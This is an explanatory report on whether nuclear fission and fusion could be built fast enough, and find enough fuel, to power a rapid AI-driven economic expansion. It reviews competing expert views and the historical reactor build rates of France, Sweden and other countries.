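# Nuclear Fission and Fusion in a Rapid Energy Expansion: Build Rates and Fuel Supply

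## Nuclear power today and the growth a takeoff would demand

Nuclear power is electricity generated from heat that atomic nuclei release. All commercial nuclear plants get that heat from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, the merging of light nuclei, powers the Sun, and engineers have been trying since the 1950s to build a power plant that uses it. In 2026, about 440 fission reactors in 31 countries supply roughly 9 percent of the world's electricity.

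Artificial intelligence has made the old question of how far nuclear power could grow more pressing. Some economists and AI researchers think that machines able to do most human work would set off economic growth far faster than any on record. If physical output rose tenfold or a hundredfold within a decade or two, energy supply would have to rise at least part of the way with it. Reactors are an obvious candidate to supply that energy because a kilogram of uranium, fully split, releases about three million times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. But they are large and slow to build, and as currently run they waste much of their fuel.

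### Energy, power and the size of the system

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. Statisticians report world energy totals in exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules) and electricity totals in terawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is the energy that one terawatt, or a trillion watts, delivers in an hour. One terawatt running for a year delivers 8,760 terawatt-hours, or 31.5 exajoules.

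The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules. That is an average of 19 terawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running day and night. The International Energy Agency's total is higher, at 655 exajoules (20.8 terawatts), according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the Energy Institute leaves out fuel that nobody trades, such as gathered firewood. About 20 terawatts is a fair round number. Supply in the Energy Institute's series grew only 1.4 percent a year over the past decade, a rate at which it would take 50 years to double.

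Most of those 20 terawatts are heat, because fossil fuels burned in engines, furnaces and boilers make up 86 percent of the supply. Coal and nuclear plants both boil water to make steam that drives a turbine and generator, and about two thirds of the heat escapes into a river, the sea or the air. Engineers therefore mark electric output with an "e" to distinguish it from heat. A single large reactor delivers one gigawatt-electric (GWe, a billion watts) at full power and makes about three gigawatts of heat to do it. A terawatt-electric (TWe) is the output of a thousand such reactors.

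The world generated 32,202 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.7 terawatts. Reactors supplied a record 2,702 terawatt-hours, or 0.31 terawatts on average, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. The association put total capacity at 400 GWe at the end of that year. Output falls short of capacity partly because reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. The reactors that ran in 2025 produced 83.7 percent of their theoretical maximum, and some others did not run at all. The IAEA (2026), the United Nations' nuclear agency, listed 415 reactors in operation in January with 376 GWe, plus 23 in suspended operation, 19 of them in Japan. The World Nuclear Association's newer *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* lists 443 operable reactors with 406 GWe and another 79 under construction.

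Nuclear output is at a record, but its share of the world's electricity has halved since the mid-1990s, when it was about 17 percent. Generation from other sources grew faster. Between 2005 and 2024 utilities retired 106 reactors and started 102. The new ones were bigger, so capacity still rose by about 21 GWe.

Nuclear's share of the world's total energy supply depends on how that energy is counted. The Energy Institute counts the heat that reactors produce, 31 exajoules, which is 5.2 percent of world supply. For solar panels it counts only the electricity. Solar and nuclear plants generated almost the same amount of electricity in 2025 (8.7 and 8.8 percent of the total), but the institute counts only about 10 exajoules for solar, a third of the nuclear figure. If only its electricity were counted, nuclear's share would be 1.7 percent. The choice of method matters for forecasts because a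 unit of electricity usually does more work than a unit of fuel. Phil MacDonald, head of the energy think tank Ember, notes in the institute's review that two thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one.

### Where the heat comes from

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a slow neutron usually splits into two lighter nuclei, which fly apart and heat the surrounding material as they collide with its atoms. The pieces together weigh about a tenth of a percent less than the original nucleus and neutron. The missing mass appears as energy, about 200 million electronvolts per split, compared with about four electronvolts from burning a carbon atom. Splitting one kilogram of uranium-235 releases 82 trillion joules, enough to supply a gigawatt of heat for about 23 hours.

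Each fission also releases two or three neutrons. If, on average, exactly one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate. Operators keep it steady with materials that absorb the surplus neutrons.

Only a few kinds of atom, called fissile, can keep such a chain going with slow neutrons. The ones that matter for power are uranium-235, plutonium-239 and uranium-233. Only uranium-235 occurs naturally in useful amounts, and it makes up 0.7 percent of mined uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which seldom splits in an ordinary reactor but turns into plutonium-239 within days of absorbing a neutron. Atoms that can become fissile this way are called fertile. Thorium-232, a common heavy metal, is also fertile and turns into uranium-233 over a few months.

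The most common type of nuclear reactor is the light-water reactor, in which ordinary water carries away heat and slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The water also absorbs some neutrons, and natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to make up for the loss, so the fuel must be enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235.

Enrichment turns nine kilograms of mined uranium into about one kilogram of fuel and eight kilograms of leftover uranium, which is uranium-238 with a trace of uranium-235 and goes into storage. Over four or five years in the reactor, about 5 percent of the fuel splits, including some plutonium that formed along the way. Operators then remove the fuel because fissile atoms have become scarce and the fragments absorb too many neutrons. By that point, about 50 grams of the original nine kilograms have split, a little over half a percent.

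The heat from all the world's reactors in 2025 corresponds to about 380 tonnes of split atoms. That is again about half a percent of the fleet's yearly uranium requirement, which the World Nuclear Association puts at 68,920 tonnes.

Most countries store their used fuel without recycling it. This once-through fuel cycle leaves more than 99 percent of the uranium's potential energy unused, nearly all of it in uranium-238. Breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume, could in principle use most of that energy.

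Fusion joins light nuclei into a heavier one. The easiest reaction to start is between deuterium and tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons in the nucleus. They form helium and a free neutron and release 17.6 million electronvolts. A single fission releases more, but deuterium and tritium are so light that a kilogram of this fuel yields about four times as much energy as a kilogram of split uranium. Both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only in a plasma hotter than 100 million degrees. This plasma has to be kept away from solid walls. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy out of the plasma, and a surrounding blanket has to absorb it and pass on the heat.

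Deuterium is plentiful in seawater. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12 years, and hardly exists in nature. A fusion plant would have to make its own tritium by letting the escaping neutrons strike lithium in a blanket around the plasma.

### Takeoff and the industrial explosion

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI capabilities, and then the economy, grow far faster than ever before. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets the economic threshold at a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. Growth of 30 percent a year is about ten times what rich countries are used to, and would double the economy every 2.6 years.

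A loop in which automated factories build more automated factories would drive such growth in the physical world. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named the loop and tried to estimate its timing in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages.

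In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Phones or sensors let an AI watch the work and advise each person in real time, while other systems plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make the average worker twice as productive and the average firm three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by about ten, and a shorter online version of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this within a few years. The factor of three for firms looks like the least certain estimate. It is based on the gap between top firms and the average firm, which comes partly from good management but also from newer equipment and better sites, which AI advice cannot reproduce.

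Once robots do every job in the chain, including making more robots, their number can grow without waiting for human workers. The last doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to run it to take on the order of a year.

One estimate of how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself compares output with capital. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the worth of their physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four. The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of manual labour a year and cost perhaps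 $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. This estimate rises to one or two years because rapid growth also requires new factories and building quickly costs more, then falls again because AI would replace the paid engineers and planners.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The body of the note gives "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The manufacturing data cover only factories, not the mines and power stations that a doubled stock of factories would need, and power stations that are slow to build would delay the doubling. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry and also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Most economists, however, expect a few percentage points of extra growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in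 *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

After the first doubling, growth should speed up, since production generally gets cheaper with experience. Forethought infers from cost records in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures as fast as living things do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time.

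### From doublings to multiples

Because doublings compound, a large multiple takes few of them. The table converts three round multiples into doublings, and into years under different assumptions. The "quickening" column starts with a doubling time of one year, which halves after every three doublings. That rate of halving matches the record of the economy as a whole in Forethought's list.

| Multiple of today | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, quickening | Years, doubling every three years | Years at energy's recent 1.4 percent growth |
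|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 10 | 166 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 20 | 331 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 30 | 497 |

Energy use can grow more slowly than output. The Energy Institute notes that over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew six-fold. If that pattern held, an economy ten times larger would use about five times the energy. But much of the saving came from better engines and a shift towards services, whereas an industrial explosion is growth in steel, machinery and chips. It is therefore reasonable, if slightly pessimistic, to assume that energy use grows by the same multiple as output.

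Nuclear power could hold its present share, with its capacity rising by the same multiple as other sources, or it could supply all of the growth. The next table shows the capacity needed in each case, assuming reactors run as steadily as they do now. The last column assumes that each unit of reactor heat replaces one unit of heat from fuel. The same figures apply to an all-electric economy in which one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel.

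| Multiple of today | World energy use | Nuclear capacity at today's share | Nuclear supplies all new electricity | Nuclear supplies all new energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 19 TW | 0.4 TWe | – | – |
| 10 times | 190 TW | 4 TWe | 40 TWe | 68 TWe |
| 100 times | 1,900 TW | 40 TWe | 435 TWe | 740 TWe |
| 1,000 times | 19,000 TW | 400 TWe | 4,400 TWe | 7,500 TWe |

Four terawatts of electric capacity would take 4,000 large reactors. Because nuclear power starts from such a small base, it would have to double three to four more times than the economy to supply all the growth. If world energy use rose tenfold in 3.3 years, the reactor fleet would have to double every five or six months to supply the whole increase. If the economy doubled every three years instead, the fleet would have to double about every year and a half.

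Global nuclear capacity could reach 1,457 GWe by 2050, according to *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. That is 3.6 times today's level, or less than two doublings in 24 years. Even the more modest goal of tripling capacity by 2050 would require construction starts to rise from eleven reactors a year now to about six times that rate by the mid-2030s. Solar power has been doubling roughly every three years and, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), will overtake nuclear generation this year.

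In the thousandfold case, the heat from reactors would limit nuclear power however fast they could be built. Reactors add heat to the planet, whereas solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed it anyway. If reactors supplied 19,000 terawatts of heat, they would add 37 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power is also limited, but at a higher level. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold.

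## Four views on whether nuclear power can carry very rapid growth

People would have to build reactors and find fuel for them long before reactors could overheat the planet. Researchers have long disputed whether this could happen fast enough, mostly in debates about climate policy, where they asked whether reactors could replace coal and gas over two or three decades. AI researchers joined the dispute only recently and are asking about much more energy in much less time.

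Some people think fission can grow fast because it has done so before. Others think reactors are too big and too slow to build to keep up with small machines made on a production line. Others expect uranium or scarce metals to run short, and a few hope fusion will make the debate irrelevant.

### The record of Sweden and France

Sweden connected its first large reactor to the grid in 1972, and by 1986 reactors supplied half of its electricity. France built many more, but at a slower pace for its size. In *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, Qvist and Brook (2015) used the two programmes to estimate that the world would need 25 to 34 years to replace all its fossil-fuelled electricity and its ageing reactors.

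Qvist and Brook assume that how much a country can build depends on the size of its economy, so the world could match Sweden's pace per dollar of output. They also think the job is easier today. Swedish engineers designed nine of the country's twelve reactors without foreign licences, whereas a government can now buy a proven design from several vendors. Countries that already run reactors, and so have regulators, produce more than 90 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The reactors that came online between 2012 and early 2014, all in China, India and South Korea, took about as long to build as Sweden's had. Sweden built at its pace to import less oil and spare four rivers from dams, without trying to cut emissions.

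Qvist and Brook's conclusion depends on steelmakers adding more of the giant presses that forge reactor vessels, and on mining, enrichment and fuel fabrication expanding in step. The world would also have to switch to fast reactors, the usual type of breeder, before the end of the century to avoid running short of fuel. They point to strong government support and standard designs in the Swedish and French programmes, but do not try to explain further why those programmes went so well. They think that whether the world follows this example depends mainly on political will, planning and public acceptance.

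Other optimists make much the same case. Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2016), including the climate scientist James Hansen, point out in *China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power* that low-carbon electricity has grown fastest during national nuclear programmes. They propose mass manufacturing and coordinated approvals, with shipyards building whole plants to be anchored 10 to 20 kilometres offshore. Lester and Rosner (2009), in *The growth of nuclear power*, call nuclear the only carbon-free source that already works on a large scale and is "expandable with few inherent limits".

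The current example is China, which has about half of the world's reactor construction. According to the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an American environmental group, China announced this year that its industry can build as many as 50 reactors at once. The group credits this capacity more to repeat builds of standard designs, long-term planning and predictable demand than to any new technology. If each reactor takes five or six years, China would finish eight to ten a year. At that pace, building the 4,000 reactors needed to keep nuclear power's present share of a tenfold larger energy system would take about four centuries.

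Under Qvist and Brook's scaling rule, an economy ten times larger would build ten times as many reactors a year, but faster growth leaves less time for reactors to accumulate. Suppose the world added nuclear output, per dollar of GDP, at Sweden's steady pace of 1975 to 1986, while the economy and its electricity use doubled every year. Reactors would then supply only about a tenth of the electricity. Optimists who rely on the historical record therefore have a good argument about expansions that take decades. For yearly doublings, they must also assume that AI and robots could build reactors about ten times faster, relative to the size of the economy, than Sweden did.

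### Small machines against large plants

The physicist Amory Lovins has argued for decades that spending money on new reactors slows the fight against climate change. Lovins (2009), in *Four Nuclear Myths*, estimated that a new reactor saves 2 to 20 times less carbon per dollar than energy efficiency and small-scale generation, and 20 to 40 times less per year. Lovins (2022), in *US nuclear power*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He argues that limited money and time should go to whatever saves the most carbon soonest, and that new reactors produce electricity at 3 to 13 times the cost of new wind or solar power, and at least a decade later.

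In 2020, utilities added 5.5 GWe of nuclear capacity and closed 5.2 GWe, while renewable capacity grew by 278 GW. Renewables run for fewer hours a year, but after correcting for that, Lovins finds that they still added more than 200 times as much annual output as nuclear did on net.

Lovins and others attribute this to unit size. Solar panels are made in factories, and manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply with each doubling of production, whereas a reactor is a construction project that a builder may repeat only a handful of times. The University of Sussex's *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research* (2020) supports this with evidence that reactors have had worse delays and cost overruns than renewable projects of similar size.

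Several companies are developing small modular reactors, which would also be made in factories. Lovins thinks they will fail because reactors scale down badly. He estimates that their electricity would at first cost about twice as much as that from large reactors, and that renewables would halve in price again before the factories reached full production, so mass production would have to cut costs at least twelvefold. Even if the reactor core were free, the plant would still be too expensive, because by his account 78 to 87 percent of the capital cost of a large light-water plant goes on the turbine, the generator, the cooling system and other non-nuclear parts. A manufacturer would also need about 50 orders to justify a factory and hundreds or thousands to bring costs down much, while one study Lovins cites estimated that the United States would need only 350 small reactors by 2050.

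A takeoff would remove that last obstacle, because four terawatts of nuclear capacity would mean more than 13,000 small reactors of 300 megawatts each, which is plenty of orders for a production line. The cost argument is harder to apply to a takeoff, because it uses prices from around 2020, which reflect wages and interest rates that a takeoff would transform.

Advocates of the two positions have also criticized each other directly. In *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power*, Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues (2018) accuse researchers such as Cao of using a per-person measure that favors nuclear power in a few chosen countries. Qvist replied in Greentech Media's *The war over renewables versus nuclear* that Lovins chose a period that favors renewables.

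Damon Binder also favors small units, for reasons that do not depend on today's prices. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a fully automated economy and estimates that solar, fossil and nuclear plants near the limits of physics could all generate as much energy as was used to build them within days or weeks. But Binder sets fission aside because reactors are large facilities that take a long time to build, and everything that goes into a plant produces nothing until it is finished.

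This delay matters more the faster the economy grows. If the economy doubles every year, the resources used to build a reactor over five years could have grown 32-fold elsewhere by the time it starts up. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years in the early phase of an industrial explosion, and again in another two. A reactor started on the first day might not be ready in time for the first doubling.

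Binder does not rule out reactors completely. If an automated economy chose to stop burning fossil fuels, Binder expects it to turn to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and to double in closer to two years than one. The objection also depends on AI not greatly shortening construction. If robots could build a reactor in six months, much of the objection would no longer apply.

### Limits on fuel, metals and sites

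Derek Abbott, an electrical engineer at the University of Adelaide, asked what would happen if reactors supplied all of the world's energy. Zyga (2011), in *Why nuclear power will never supply the world's energy needs*, gives a summary of the analysis. The world then used about 15 terawatts, which at one gigawatt per plant would take 15,000 reactors. Abbott went through what those reactors would require and found trouble nearly everywhere:

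- Each reactor, with its exclusion zone and its share of mines and fuel plants, takes up 20.5 square kilometres. Together the 15,000 would cover a little more than the area of Italy, and every site would need plenty of cooling water and a safe distance from cities and natural hazards.
- Reactors last 40 to 60 years. With a life of 50 years, builders would have to finish almost one a day just to replace those that wear out, although each takes 6 to 12 years to build.
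- Operators had suffered 11 full or partial core melts in 14,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 15,000 reactors would have about one a month.
- Uranium that miners can extract at a profit would last 80 years at the rate of use at the time, but less than five years at 15 terawatts.
- Nobody had agreed on a method of waste disposal, and inspectors could hardly keep track of weapons material at 15,000 sites.

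Abbott (2012), in *Limits to growth*, considers metals a harder limit than uranium. He lists hafnium, which absorbs neutrons, beryllium, which reflects them, zirconium for fuel tubes, and niobium for strengthening steel. Chipmakers and other industries compete for some of these metals. Neutrons also make reactor parts radioactive, so in many cases they could not be recycled for a very long time. Abbott concludes that even one terawatt of nuclear power would stretch resources considerably and that the money would do more good in solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to make steam.

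Some of this arithmetic is too pessimistic. Most of the 15 terawatts was heat from fuel, and an electric economy could do the same work with far fewer reactors. Several reactors can share a site. Even if each reactor takes ten years to build, 300 could be finished each year with about 3,000 under construction at any time. The accident estimate assumes that new reactors would melt down as often as old ones. The metals problem depends on reactor design. Light-water reactors generally do without beryllium reflectors, and boron can replace hafnium in control rods. Zirconium is harder to avoid, but it is more common in the Earth's crust than copper.

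The scale of a takeoff strengthens Abbott's argument, though. If the world's energy system grew tenfold and reactors supplied all the growth, the world would need some 68,000 of them, more than four times the number Abbott thought impossible.

The physicist Michael Dittmar is more concerned with how fast uranium can be mined than with how much there is. In *The End of Cheap Uranium*, Dittmar (2011) compared early estimates of deposits with what miners eventually extracted, and found that in most countries they got only 50 to 70 percent. Based on records from Canada and Australia, he proposed that a deposit yields uranium at a steady rate for about ten years and then runs out, so its total yield is roughly ten times its annual output. He applied this rule to all the larger mines operating or planned, and projected that world production would peak at no more than about 58,000 tonnes a year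 around 2015 and fall to 41,000 by 2030. Reactors needed about 68,000 tonnes a year. He therefore expected shortages, and recommended that the world phase out nuclear power before a lack of fuel forced it to.

Dittmar rejects the usual answer that higher prices would increase the uranium supply. Europe's production collapsed around 1990 as its deposits ran down, although its reactors still needed 21,000 tonnes a year. Cheaper imports could also explain the collapse. Dittmar's forecast covered only mines that companies already ran or planned. Nuclear output reached a record in 2025, so the forced phase-out has not happened. The concern about mining rates still applies to a takeoff, which would need new mines at an unprecedented pace.

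The physicist Bernard Cohen took the opposite view of fuel. In *Breeder reactors* (1983), he accepted that uranium would last light-water reactors only a few tens of years. But breeders get so much more energy from each kilogram that their operators could afford very expensive uranium, including the traces dissolved in seawater. Cohen proposed that breeders count as renewable if the word means available at present costs for as long as the Sun lasts, about five billion years. *Long-term energy solutions* (Cohen, 2004) adds that rivers wash enough new uranium into the sea each year to supply 20 times the world's electricity use in 2004. That would be about 40 terawatts, in the range that a tenfold larger economy might use. An economy larger than that would have to draw down the uranium already in the oceans, which Cohen estimated could cover 2004's electricity use for seven million years.

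Abbott and Cohen largely agree about how much uranium the sea contains. By Abbott's own figures, it could fuel breeders for 300,000 years at 15 terawatts. They disagree about cost. Abbott thinks that breeders are too complex and expensive to compete, and that as the uranium in seawater becomes more dilute, the volume of water to process would become impractical within 30 years. Neither addresses how quickly breeders could multiply. Cohen considers how long the fuel would last, but very rapid growth would also require enough fuel to start thousands of new reactors within a few years.

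### Hopes for fusion

Fusion would avoid several of these problems, because a fusion plant needs no uranium and cannot melt down. Private companies promise the first fusion power plants within about a decade, and some AI researchers think advanced AI would bring them sooner and in larger numbers.

In a 2023 online debate about AI timelines, one commenter thought large-scale fusion quite plausible within five years of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans do), as long as policy did not hold growth back. The commenter argued that a million superintelligent systems, with a cooperative country at their disposal, might design an economy that grows far faster than any that people have run. This argument relied little on plasma physics.

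The commenter was answering someone who gave less than a 0.1 percent chance that energy use would rise a thousandfold in 10 to 20 years. The sceptic agreed that AI could build many power plants at once, but doubted that it could build any single plant much faster than people do. Another participant objected that even a perfect design would need new factories to make the tools, and then more factories to make the plants.

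Both sides were guessing about a step that hardly anyone has studied. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that researchers across the field have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It recommends starting from one concretely defined technology and explicit assumptions about the AI, which neither commenter did for fusion.

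Other sceptics accept that fusion may work but expect it to matter little. If engineers demonstrate a plant after growth has taken off, other energy sources will already have been doubling for years. Binder expects fusion plants to take even longer to build than fission reactors, and Abbott thinks many of the obstacles to 15,000 fission plants would also apply to fusion.

### What abundant labour would change

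Cao, Lovins, Abbott, and Qvist and Brook all wrote about replacing fossil fuels over decades. Dittmar asked whether existing and planned reactors would have enough fuel, and Cohen asked how long uranium could last. Only Binder and the online commenters considered a takeoff, so the older arguments need adjusting before they apply to one.

Arguments about money change the most. Lovins and Abbott both object that money spent on reactors could be better spent elsewhere. If AI did the engineering and robots did the construction, both reactors and solar panels would become cheaper, and the savings might be larger for reactors, which need so much skilled work on site. Lovins also blames the failure of recent American and French projects partly on a long gap in construction, during which companies lost their suppliers and their managers' experience. AI systems could acquire that experience quickly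 and retain it. But delays would do much more harm, which strengthens the objection that reactors are slow.

More labour would change the physical premises less. Robots could open many mines at once and dig poorer ore, but they could not put more uranium into a deposit. The rate at which a breeder makes new fuel depends on neutrons, not labour. Fusion researchers would still have to build machines and run them. AI also would not automatically supply the political will that Qvist and Brook's argument depends on, or persuade towns to accept thousands of new sites.

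### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to seven questions:

1. How fast have countries built reactors, and could the world match the best of them? Lovins and Qvist look at much the same history and draw opposite conclusions.
2. What sets the pace of construction? AI could quickly relieve a shortage of engineers or a slow approval process, but perhaps not a shortage of forging presses or the time that concrete needs to harden.
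3. How soon could a nuclear plant produce enough to build another like itself? Binder's case for solar power depends on the answer, including the years of construction before the plant produces anything.
4. How much uranium can miners extract, at what cost, and how quickly could they raise production?
5. How fast can breeders make fuel for more breeders? If they take decades to double their stock, Cohen's enormous reserves would be of little use in a takeoff.
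6. When will fusion plants produce electricity reliably and at a reasonable cost, and how much could AI bring that date forward?
7. Once one fusion plant works, how fast could others follow? Each would need large, precise components and a first supply of tritium.

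## How fast countries have built reactors

France and Sweden built reactors faster for their size than any other country of their time, and both did most of their building between 1974 and 1990. France is the more useful example for a rapid energy expansion because it was a large industrial economy that made most of the equipment itself, and because documents from the time show quite clearly why construction slowed.

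### The Messmer plan

On 6 March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced on prime-time television that the country would build nuclear power stations on a large scale. President Georges Pompidou, who had made the decision, died less than four weeks later. According to Géopolitique de l'électricité's *La survie de l'industrie française de la production d'électricité*, the subject never came up in the election campaign that followed, and there was no sign of opposition in a National Assembly debate in May 1975.

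France hurried because of oil. Arab producers had imposed an embargo in October 1973, and the price had quadrupled. France relied on imported oil for 70 percent of its energy, while Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal, as Chalmers points out in *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. But officials and engineers had agreed on a big nuclear programme before the embargo, according to *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009). An early planning sketch, discussed in the engineers' magazine PCM (1973), projected that reactors would generate 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, which would have taken 160 reactors of 1,000 megawatts. France eventually built 58 pressurised-water reactors.

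Messmer's plan was to order about 13 GWe within two years. Counts of the first orders differ. *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique* (Chauty 1975), a report for the French Senate, lists 13 reactors for 1974 and 1975, two of which the government then dropped, and another 12 GWe for 1976 and 1977. Grubler counts six orders in 1974 and Chalmers counts sixteen, most likely because one bulk contract covered reactors on which work began over several years. Either way, the pace was about six reactors a year.

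The state utility Électricité de France (EDF) placed all the orders. At first EDF wanted competing suppliers, so it ordered pressurized-water reactors from Framatome, which held a licence from the American company Westinghouse, and boiling-water reactors from a rival with a licence from General Electric. A Senate committee had argued for years that France was too small to support both. In the summer of 1975 the government agreed and dropped the boiling-water type, which left Framatome as the only builder. Because Westinghouse owned 45 percent of Framatome, the government asked it to sell two thirds of that stake to the French atomic energy commission. Framatome opened a factory for heavy components the same year. It also installed a 9,000-ton forging press that could produce four or five pressure-vessel shells a year, according to Chalmers.

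EDF bought reactors in series, each with a fixed design. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the utility, later recalled what engineers heard when they suggested an improvement: it would go on file for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". Grubler gives the size of each series and its average construction time:

| Series | Size (GWe) | Reactors | Built between | Average construction time (months) |
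|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 0.9 | 6 | 1971 and 1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 0.9 | 18 | 1974 and 1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 0.9 | 10 | 1976 and 1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 1.3 | 8 | 1977 and 1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1.3 | 12 | 1979 and 1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1984 and 1999 | 126 |

The first reactors to come out of this system reached the grid in 1977. EDF then connected about 50 GWe between 1980 and 1990, three quarters of the whole programme. The pace varied a great deal from year to year:

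| Year | Reactors connected | Capacity (GWe, gross) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1979 | 2 a year | 1.9 a year |
| 1980 | 7 | 6.7 |
| 1981 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 1982 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1983 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1984 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1985 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 1986 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 1987 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 1988 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 3 | 4.1 |

The forecasts behind the orders were far too high. Planners assumed electricity use would keep doubling every ten years, as it had since the war. *Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, reports that in 1973 the government's nuclear advisory commission expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985 and 750 in 2000. Actual consumption was 303 and 430.

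In the debate on the 1975 budget, a committee of the French Senate asked for six or seven new reactors a year for the rest of the decade. A year later Chauty, reporting for the same committee, thought the pace would almost certainly drop, since the government had just cut its energy target for 1985 by 16 percent. But EDF went on ordering five or six reactors a year until the end of the 1970s, and the commission was still projecting 158 GWe for 2000 in its last reports.

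François Mitterrand promised during the 1981 presidential campaign to pause the nuclear programme, but after he won, the new National Assembly voted 331 to 67 to continue it. The government slowed the programme in 1982 and 1983 by cutting the next batch of orders from nine reactors to six. An internal review found that France needed no more reactors to meet demand, though a few orders would preserve the industry's skills. Orders fell to about two a year, and after 1986 EDF ordered only two more reactors. EDF had cancelled none of its earlier orders, so it had more capacity than it could use. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output, promoted electric heating so successfully that two thirds of new homes had it, and learned to run reactors below full power when demand was low.

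This makes the French figures hard to treat as a maximum build rate. EDF built reactors to match forecasts of demand, then stopped because that demand did not appear. Limits at Framatome's factory and EDF's building sites did not cause the fall in orders.

### Sweden and the other builders

Sweden's programme had twelve reactors, about a fifth as many as France's, for a population less than a sixth as large. The paper by Qvist and Brook that the optimists rely on measures it in kilowatt-hours of yearly nuclear output added per person per year. (If a country of one million people generates 500 million kilowatt-hours more this year than last, it has added 500 per person.)

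From 1975 to 1986 Sweden added an average of 652 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity per person each year, according to Qvist and Brook. The average was 740 in the best five years, 1982 to 1986, and the figure for 1986 alone was 1,326. The 1986 figure was unusually high because it was the first full year of operation for two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each, which had started up in the spring of 1985. The 1975 to 1986 average of 652 falls to 537 if the count begins with the first grid connection in 1972, and to 323 if it begins with the start of research in 1962.

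Sweden's total electricity consumption doubled between 1970 and 1986, and the amount used for heating rose more than fivefold. The reactor programme ended because parliament, after a referendum in 1980, limited the country to the twelve reactors that were already running or planned.

Other countries with big programmes were well behind on this measure. The table shows the average yearly increase in each country's nuclear output over a decade of fast growth, divided by its population in the middle of that decade. The figures are approximate, except for Sweden's, which comes from Qvist and Brook.

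| Country | Period | Output added each year (TWh) | Added per person each year (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1975–1986 | 5.4 | 652 |
| France | 1980–1990 | 25 | 440 |
| South Korea | 1995–2005 | 8 | 170 |
| United States | 1980–1990 | 33 | 140 |
| Japan | 1975–1985 | 13 | 110 |
| China | 2015–2025 | 29 | 20 |

The United Arab Emirates, a small country, has probably matched Sweden's build rate per person since. It bought four reactors from South Korea, connected them to the grid between 2020 and 2024, and now generates about 40 terawatt-hours a year from them. For a population of 10 or 11 million, that is an average increase of roughly 750 kilowatt-hours per person each year over five years. The Emirates could build this fast because a foreign industry was ready to supply everything. The world as a whole has no outside supplier, which is a reason to treat France as a better guide than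 small countries to how fast the world could build.

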